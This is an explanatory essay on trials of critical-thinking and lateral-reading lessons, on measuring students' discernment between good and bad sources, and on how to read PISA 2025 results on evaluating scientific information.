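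Both research groups wrote tests that closely matched their lessons, and such tests tend to show larger effects. In Kenya, the taught students scored 0.55 standard deviations higher after a year, which would put the average taught student above about 71 percent of the untaught students. A test written by someone who had never seen the lessons would probably have shown a smaller difference.

### Using the lessons outside school

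A better way to check whether students can use a lesson is to ask them about a claim they came across in their own lives. In the secondary trials, researchers chose ten students at random from each school and asked them to recall a health claim from the past week, say what it was based on and judge whether that made it reliable.

Among students who got the earlier steps right, 62 percent of those taught judged the claim's reliability correctly, compared with 42 percent of the others. This comparison leaves out everyone who failed an earlier step, and the lessons may have affected who failed. Among all students who attempted the task, about 23 percent of those taught and 12 percent of the others got every step right. The lessons roughly doubled the share who could do the whole task, but more than three-quarters of the taught students still couldn't.

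The lessons made less difference to what students decided to do. Among those who had made a decision, 84 percent of the taught students and 90 percent of the others gave personal experience as a reason. Fourteen percent of the taught students and 9 percent of the others cited advice from a health professional or researcher. Chance could explain either difference. The results show no sign that students who had learned to question claims stopped listening to professionals.

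Some students learned the opposite of what the lessons taught. About half the teachers said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as examples. Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025), in *Participants' experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention*, interviewed students, teachers and parents about such problems. After a lesson used the claim that toothpaste cures pimples as an example of an unreliable claim, one student went home and tried it. Another thought charcoal was a good remedy if enough people recommended it, although the lessons taught that wide use doesn't make a treatment effective.

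Other students had understood the lessons but didn't know when to stop doubting. A teacher described students who came back from hospital and asked whether they should really take all the painkillers they had been given. The teacher found it hard to persuade them to follow the doctors' advice. One student worried about refusing a helpful medicine because the reasons for taking it seemed weak. Others argued with their parents about herbal remedies, and two said the arguments had ended in physical punishment.

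Oxman and colleagues found no sign that the lessons had caused harmful distrust of people or organisations, but the questions about painkillers come close to that, and interviews can't show how common such doubts were. They also say that researchers who test lessons in critical thinking about health generally don't look for harms. A lesson could reduce both problems by teaching students when a doctor's word is enough, and by returning to each false example at the end to ask what the class now believes about it.

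### Critical thinking courses in general

Most research on teaching critical thinking isn't about health. In *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015), Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 comparisons from experiments and near-experiments that measured critical thinking with standardised tests. Students who received the teaching scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on average, which would place the average student above about 62 percent of the comparison group. Discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring all seemed to help.

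Researchers had not written these tests to match a particular course, so the gains show that students can apply what they learn to unfamiliar questions. But a typical question presents a short passage and asks whether a conclusion follows from it, so a good score shows that a student can analyse an argument when a test tells her to. She may not think to do so when her uncle recommends a diet, and if she does, she may not know enough about nutrition to judge his advice.

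An earlier meta-analysis by Abrami's group, published in 2008, gives some idea of what helps students apply these skills to new subjects. It compared courses that explicitly teach the principles of good reasoning with courses that only ask students to think hard about a subject and expect them to pick up the principles on the way. The second kind had almost no effect, at 0.09 standard deviations. The largest effect, 0.94, came from courses that taught the principles separately and also had students use them in a subject. The 0.94 figure is probably too high, because the differences between types of course were much smaller in the 2015 analysis. A science teacher who wants her students to notice missing comparison groups in advertisements should probably tell them to look for these, and not assume that they will learn to do so from their experiments.

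### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving a web page to check other sources for information about who is behind it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew identified the practice by watching professional fact-checkers, historians and university students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it closely, and its appearance often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and looked for information about the site elsewhere.

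A student can follow the same procedure:

1. Before reading much of the page, she opens a new tab.
2. She searches for the name of the organisation or author, perhaps with a word such as "funding".
3. She looks down the list of results before clicking on any of them, and chooses one from a source that is independent of the organisation. The first result is often the organisation's own site.
4. If she has never heard of the organisation, she reads its Wikipedia entry to get her bearings, then follows the entry's references to check anything important.
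5. She returns to the original page only if it now seems worth reading.

Education Week (2023) gives the example of ILSI, a nutrition research group with ties to food companies. Readers could not learn from its website that Coca-Cola had left the group, or that Mars had left because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", but they could find both facts by searching elsewhere. Searching for the people behind a story is also safer than searching for its headline. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, headline searches often turned up unreliable sites.

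Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested lessons on lateral reading in an ordinary school district. According to Stanford Graduate School of Education, the study involved about 500 students taking a compulsory government course at the district's six high schools, in a midwestern city, in spring 2019. Half the students took only the usual course. The other half also had six one-hour lessons on judging online sources, spread over three months and taught by teachers trained in the method. This second group improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible.

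The district's own teachers gave the lessons in a required course, so other schools could probably do the same. But the researchers tested students only before and after the lessons, and students who have just spent six hours learning to open a new tab are likely to open one on the test. The study doesn't show whether they would still do so a year later, at home, when they agreed with an article.

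Live teaching may not be necessary. In *Lateral reading* (2021), college students learned the method from materials in an online course they could take in their own time. The same approach might suit adults, who are harder to reach than schoolchildren.

#### Science sources

Judging a science website also takes some knowledge of how scientists check each other's work, so Pimentel (2025) taught high-school students a version of these skills designed for science (*Learning to evaluate sources of science (mis)information on the internet*). The study was exploratory and had only 43 students, so it is better evidence that such lessons can be taught than of how much they help. *Science Education for the Internet Age*, also by Pimentel, recommends adding source checks to science lessons that teachers already give. In a unit on infectious disease, for example, students could look up who runs a vaccine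 website before reading its claims about immunity.

In an online experiment reported in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022), Folco Panizza and colleagues showed social media posts about science to 5,387 people and asked whether the information was valid. Some people first saw a pop-up that advised them to read laterally, by looking at other websites and not simply clicking on the first search result. The pop-up led more people to check, but made them more accurate only when they didn't know the source. Paying people for right answers improved their accuracy more generally, so part of the problem was that many people hadn't tried very hard.

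#### Trials outside the United States

In Canada, 2,278 middle-school and high-school students took a course called CTRL-F, which taught them to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) found that students became more likely to prefer these methods and to use them. This is encouraging, but a student can use the right method and still be misled, for example by looking up an organisation and believing a flattering article that it paid for.

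*Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues, reports a much larger trial, with about 13,500 students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Some received a four-month course on health misinformation, which taught them how to judge information and why doing so matters. They became better at telling true information from false, relied more on science in health decisions and relied less on unreliable news sources. Four months after the course, the effects remained, and the students were also better at recognising false political claims, which the course had not covered. Their parents also improved.

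This trial is some of the best evidence that students can apply such skills to a new subject. But the course combined several kinds of teaching, so we can't tell which of them produced the result.

### Warnings about fake experts

Some lessons prepare people for a particular trick before they see it. Researchers call this inoculation, after vaccines that use a weakened germ to prepare the body for the real one. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested it in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). In one experiment with about 400 Americans, some participants read about the Oregon Petition on climate change, while others read a warning before reading about the petition. The warning explained how tobacco companies had used people who looked like experts to make scientists seem divided about smoking, and it showed an old advertisement in which thousands of doctors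 appeared to endorse a cigarette brand.

Without the warning, the petition made people think that fewer climate scientists agreed about global warming, and it influenced strong supporters of free markets most. The warning largely cancelled these effects. The warning used tobacco as its example, so people must have recognised the same trick in a different subject. This transfer is narrow but useful, because people who want to make a consensus look weak often use the same few methods.

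The participants answered questions straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the protection lasts. Rakoen Maertens, Frederik Anseel and Sander van der Linden published a smaller experiment in 2020 in which a similar warning still protected people a week later. By comparison, researchers followed the Ugandan children for a year.

A warning could also make people too suspicious. Someone who has learned that lists of experts can mislead might dismiss a proper survey of climate scientists as another fake petition. A teacher could guard against this by showing students a fake petition alongside a proper survey and asking what makes the survey better evidence.

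### Trust in science and a critical mindset

The trials so far compare lessons with no lessons. *Misplaced trust* (O’Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) came closer to comparing trust with reasoning directly. In the first three of its four experiments, American adults read a false story. Two experiments used a story about a government making a fictional virus in a laboratory and covering it up, and the other used one about genetically modified food causing tumours. Some participants read a version that quoted scientists and mentioned their research, and others read one that quoted activists.

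Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted science. The researchers then estimated how strongly people with high and low trust believed each version, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Story and sample | High trust, scientists quoted | High trust, activists quoted | Low trust, scientists quoted | Low trust, activists quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 532 people online | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
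| Virus, 472 people chosen to resemble the US population | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food, 605 people online | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

People who trusted science believed the story much more when it quoted scientists. For people with low trust, the scientists made little or no difference. Still, in every row, people with high trust believed each version less than people with low trust did. Trust protected them well against the activists' version, but the scientific details removed most of that protection. The Journalist's Resource quotes the researchers as concluding that broad trust can leave people open to pseudoscience, not "that trust of science is risky".

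Participants also took a short test on research methods. In one question, they had to choose the evidence that would best support a claim that a vibrating dumbbell builds strength. The right answer was a comparison between people who had used it and people who had trained with ordinary dumbbells. In all three experiments, people who did well on the test believed the false stories less. Learning about methods may not have caused the difference, since people who know about them probably differ from others in many ways.

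Knowledge of methods also had an unexpected drawback in the third experiment, where adding scientific details to a story increased belief mainly among people who had more of that knowledge. The researchers traced this to one version of the story, which described a real mouse experiment from a peer-reviewed journal but didn't mention that the journal had since retracted the paper. Readers who knew what a good study looks like could find signs of one in the story, but they would have had to look up the paper to discover the retraction.

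#### A prompt to think critically

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to change people's thinking before they read the story about modified food. They asked one group for three examples of people needing to think for themselves and not blindly trust what the media or others tell them. A second group gave three examples of science saving lives or benefiting humanity. A comparison group described three interesting landscapes.

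Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, average belief in the story was 3.23 after the critical prompt, 3.40 after the prompt about science and 3.54 after the landscapes. The critical prompt lowered belief by about 0.3 points compared with the landscapes, while the prompt about science made no clear difference. The difference between the two prompts could easily have been chance in this group, but it was larger and statistically significant when the researchers included everyone.

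Every story in these experiments was false, so people could do well by doubting everything they read. Someone who has just written about the danger of blind trust might also doubt a true story about vaccines. To distinguish good judgement from general suspicion, the researchers would have had to measure discernment, the difference between how often people accept good claims and how often they accept bad ones.

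The prompt about science also only reminded people that science has done good. It didn't teach them to judge experts by checking whether a quoted scientist exists, works in the right field or has colleagues who agree. These results are a warning for schools that teach students only to admire science. They are much weaker evidence about schools that teach students to find out who is speaking, because a student who looked for other reports of the fictional virus would have found none.

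### Comparing the two kinds of teaching

The evidence that lessons can last is strongest for reasoning. Researchers tested the Ugandan children and the secondary students again after a year, and most of the effect remained. The longest follow-up among the trials of source judgement was four months, in Bihar, and that course taught more than source judgement. Without later tests, it is unclear whether students forget lateral reading faster. It may be easier to remember, because it consists of a few steps instead of nine or 12 principles.

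Students who learned to reason about treatments could apply the principles to health claims from their own lives, though most still made mistakes. There is less evidence that they would reason better about a tax or an election. Students should be able to use lateral reading in more subjects, because its steps are the same for a tax as for a vaccine. But the district study tested students on the kind of task they had practised, and they may not read laterally when nobody has asked them to judge a source.

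None of these trials tested whether students could judge an AI chatbot's answers. The usual steps would need some changes, because a chatbot combines material from many places and students would learn little about a particular answer by looking up the company that made the chatbot. They could instead ask where a claim came from, open the source and read laterally about it.

Comparing effect sizes would not show which kind of teaching is better, because one set of researchers counted right answers about fair comparisons and small studies, while the other looked at how students judged websites. The right answer can even differ between the two curricula. Suppose a nurse tells a student that a vaccine prevents measles but doesn't mention any research. By the standard in the Ugandan questionnaire, the student should not be very sure. A student who has learned to judge sources could find out that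 the nurse is qualified and that health agencies agree with her, and then be confident.

None of these trials gave one group of students lessons in reasoning and another the same number of hours on judging experts, then gave both the same test. A fair comparison would also need a group that had half of each and a group that had neither. The test would have to use claims whose truth is already known, so that the right answers didn't depend on either curriculum. It should include true claims from real experts, false claims from impostors, and a few mistaken claims from real experts. Half the claims could be about a subject the lessons hadn't covered, and the students should take the test again a year later.

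## Testing whether students can tell good sources from bad

A student who doubts everything does well on a test that counts only the falsehoods she rejects, as with O'Brien and colleagues' false stories. A course could raise students' scores on such a test just by making them more suspicious, even if they also stopped believing their doctors. A fair test has to include trustworthy sources too, and count how many of them each student accepts.

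### Discernment and suspicion

Suppose a teacher shows her class 20 health websites, 10 good and 10 bad, and asks which ones they would trust. Some students then take course A and others take course B, and everyone judges a similar set of websites afterwards. The average student's results are:

| | Good sites accepted | Bad sites accepted | Bad sites rejected | Gap between good and bad accepted |
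|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After course A | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| After course B | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Students in both courses rejected the same number of bad sites. Students who took course B did so without rejecting more good ones, but students who took course A also accepted three fewer good sites than before. Their gap is still 2 and they still judge 12 of the 20 sites correctly, so they have become more suspicious but no more accurate. A teacher who counted only the rejected bad sites would conclude that the two courses were equally successful.

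The gap in the last column measures discernment. Response bias is a person's tendency to accept or reject sources regardless of their quality. Course A changed only students' response bias, while course B improved their discernment.

Extra suspicion can still be useful, depending on which sources students see outside school. If 90 of every 100 are good, course A leads students to reject three more bad sources but also 27 more good ones. If 90 are bad, it leads them to reject 27 more bad sources and three more good ones. Course B is better in both cases, because it leads them to reject just as many bad sources without rejecting any more good ones.

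#### The signal-detection measure

Researchers often measure discernment with a method from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. The theory assumes that each website gives a student an impression of how trustworthy it is. Good sites make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary and some bad sites look better than some good ones. The student draws a line somewhere and accepts every site above it. Response bias is where she draws the line. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average impression that good sites make and the average impression that bad sites make, in standard deviations:

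sensitivity = z(share of good sites accepted) − z(share of bad sites accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Before teaching, students accept 80 percent of the good sites, so their line is 0.84 standard deviations below the average good site. They accept 60 percent of the bad sites, so the line is 0.25 below the average bad site. The two averages are therefore about 0.59 apart, and this distance is the students' sensitivity. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 0.52 after course A, which is almost unchanged, and about 1.37 after course B, which is more than double.

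This measure does not always agree with the simple gap. If one student accepts 95 percent of good sites and 75 percent of bad ones, and another accepts 60 and 40 percent, both have a 20-point gap, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.97 and the second 0.51. The simple gap is easier to explain to a class, while the signal-detection measure is better for comparing people who are suspicious to different degrees. However, it assumes that impressions of good and bad sites vary equally. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking for ratings instead of a yes or no, and checking how well the ratings separate good sites from bad at every possible cutoff.

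In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used ratings in this way to reanalyse five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, two online games that teach people how misinformation works. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games made players more inclined to call any item false, as happened after course A, but no better at telling true items from false ones.

A test with ten good websites and ten bad ones is long enough to compare classes but too short to grade a single student. A student who accepts 80 percent of good sites and 60 percent of bad ones in the long run would accept, on average, two more good sites than bad ones on this test, but luck could easily make the difference 0 or 4. The average difference for 30 such students would usually be between about 1.6 and 2.4.

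### Ways of testing

The cheapest test is a questionnaire that asks students whether they check sources. It can reach hundreds of thousands of people, but it measures only what they say about themselves. Students who have just finished a course on checking sources know which answer their teacher hopes for. Questionnaires can also ask for ratings of other people, as the Muenster inventory does with experts, but a high rating is correct only if the expert deserves it.

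Researchers can instead show everyone the same prepared pages and ask how far they trust each one. This makes discernment easy to calculate, but the good and bad pages must be equally polished. If the bad pages are full of spelling mistakes, students can do well by judging appearances and then be fooled by a well-designed fraudulent site. Students who have learned lateral reading are also at a disadvantage if they can't leave the page.

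A live web task lets students search as they would at home. Joel Breakstone and colleagues gave such tasks to 3,446 American high-school students for *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021). One task was to judge a website about climate change with ties to the fossil fuel industry, and 96 percent of students never considered why those ties might make the site less credible. Many went by how the site looked or how it described itself. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since students who judge a site by its "About" page may believe they have checked it.

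Live tasks are harder to mark and to repeat. A website can disappear between the first test and the second, or a newspaper can expose it, so that the second class finds the answer at the top of the search results. Students also know they are taking a test. A student who investigates a site because the task requires it may not investigate one a friend sends her.

Asking students for their reasons makes any of these tests more informative. Suppose two students reject the vaccine safety institute that Dr Marsh registered himself. One found out that it has no staff except Marsh, and the other never trusts addresses that end in ".org". Only the first has learned something useful, and the second will also reject the Mayo Clinic. But written reasons favour students who write well, and students can make up a reason after deciding. A list of reasons to choose from may give them an idea they would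 not have had. A live task followed by a short conversation would avoid most of these problems, but few schools have time to do that with every student.

A reasonable compromise for a whole class is to give students 20 matched pages, allow them to leave the pages, and ask for their reasons on three or four. The teacher can calculate discernment from all 20 and use the reasons to see what students are doing right or wrong.

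### Judging sources in PISA 2025

The largest test of these skills so far is part of PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round, and the results came out in September 2026.

PISA 2025 focused on science and included a new competency, which the OECD calls researching, evaluating and using scientific information for decision making and action. According to the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*, it requires pupils to critically assess the credibility of both scientific information and information only presented as scientific. A 2023 draft of the OECD's *PISA 2025 Science Framework* explains that this matters because people will have to get knowledge during their lives from libraries and the internet, not from their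 own scientific investigations. The draft counts knowing how to judge experts' proficiency and why consensus is important as part of understanding science. This is close to the aim of producing competent outsiders.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* describes what students can do at each level of the science scale. At Level 2, which the OECD treats as the minimum for taking part in society, they can choose a relevant source for a decision and judge its credibility by one basic criterion, such as expertise or scientific consensus. For example, a student might have to choose the best source on whether fluoride is safe from a toothpaste advertisement, a celebrity's blog and a dental association's leaflet. She couldn't answer by doubting all three. At Levels 3 and 4 students can compare sources and give fuller justifications. At the top two levels they can assess credibility when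 the information is complex and comes from several sources.

On average across OECD countries, 74 percent of students reached Level 2 or above in science, and 7 percent reached the top two levels. These figures cover science as a whole, so they do not show how many students can judge a source. A student could reach Level 2 mainly by explaining everyday phenomena well.

The OECD also reports a score for each competency. The average for evaluating and using information was 480. Students in Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the Chinese jurisdictions that took part, averaged 596, and those in Singapore 566. The United Kingdom and Australia scored 515, and the United States 509. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* gives OECD averages of 485 for girls and 476 for boys. The OECD estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year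 of schooling.

These scores are not directly comparable with those for the other two competencies, because each scale has its own questions and international distribution. It is safer to compare a country's position on one scale with its position on another. American students were relatively strong at evaluating information and relatively weak at evaluating scientific investigations. Students in Chinese Taipei were among the best in the world at science overall but did comparatively poorly on evaluating information.

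These differences are small compared with those between countries. No country's score for evaluating information was more than 16 points from its overall science score, while overall scores ranged from 335 to 597 among the systems with separate competency scores. The scores are similar partly because questions about information also count towards the overall score. But the similarity fits Osborne and colleagues' view that people need some science to judge scientific sources. It may also mean that all three competency scores depend heavily on how well students read and how hard they try. So the results don't show whether a school should spend its next hour on source checking or on ordinary science.

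Because the competency is new, these scores can't show whether students are getting better or worse at it. In reading, however, *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports large falls in success on tasks that involve evaluating information, reflecting critically and combining several pieces of evidence. The share of hasty reading, the OECD's term for answering quickly but wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent.

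### Are over half of students vulnerable to misinformation?

PISA also included a questionnaire. The OECD's *Student attitudes towards learning* sorts students by whether they agreed with two statements. One was that people should compare what a source tells them with several other reliable sources before accepting it. The other was that "we should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies". The average shares across OECD countries were:

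| | Puts scientific studies first | Puts common sense first |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with checking sources | 46% | 37% |
| Does not agree with checking sources | 11% | 5% |

The OECD's publications differ on the bottom row. In the summary, as here, 11 percent of students trust scientific evidence without checking, but a table in the full chapter gives 11 percent as the share who reject both checking and science. The summary is probably right, because the chapter also reports that 43 percent of students favoured common sense, which is much closer to 37 plus 5 than to 37 plus 11.

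The OECD infers from these answers that over half of students may be vulnerable to misinformation, since only 46 percent both check sources and put scientific evidence first. But the questionnaire measured whether students think people should check sources, not whether they do so themselves, and the summary described their agreement as "reported checking". This agreement is weak evidence that students check sources, just as agreeing that people should exercise more is weak evidence that someone exercises.

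The 37 percent who agreed with both statements are the hardest group to interpret. Some may check a claim carefully and then ignore what they find because it feels wrong, which would make them vulnerable. Others may have meant only that people shouldn't believe every headline about a new study, which is good advice. Still others may have agreed with both because they tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which is another kind of response bias. The group is also large in several countries whose students do well in science, including Estonia, Finland and Japan, where it is 39 to 47 percent.

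The OECD compared these answers with test results. Students who favoured both checking and science averaged 532 in science, while those who favoured checking and common sense averaged 466. So the answers are related to performance, but the two groups were also 66 points apart in reading, at 512 and 446. General ability, or just reading the statements more carefully, could explain much of the difference. It would be more useful to compare the groups' scores on questions about judging sources, after accounting for how well they read.

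The 11 percent who put science first without agreeing that sources need checking are not all vulnerable either. A girl who believes her doctor about a tetanus vaccine without consulting several other sources is being sensible. But the same habit would make her more likely to believe a false story that quotes scientists, as it did for people with high trust in science in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Her answers to two general statements can't show how she would respond to her doctor or to such a story.

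The 46 percent who gave the approved answers may also be vulnerable. Almost all of Breakstone's students overlooked the significance of a website's ties to the fossil fuel industry, and many of them would surely have agreed that people should check their sources. An anti-vaccine campaigner might agree too, and check each claim against three other anti-vaccine sites that he considers reliable. The OECD is therefore probably right that many 15-year-olds are vulnerable, but its questionnaire doesn't show that the share is just over half. The true figure could be considerably higher or lower, and finding it would require testing students on both good and bad sources.

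The sources students use are also changing. Across OECD countries, 46 percent of students now use AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. The OECD will include media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA.
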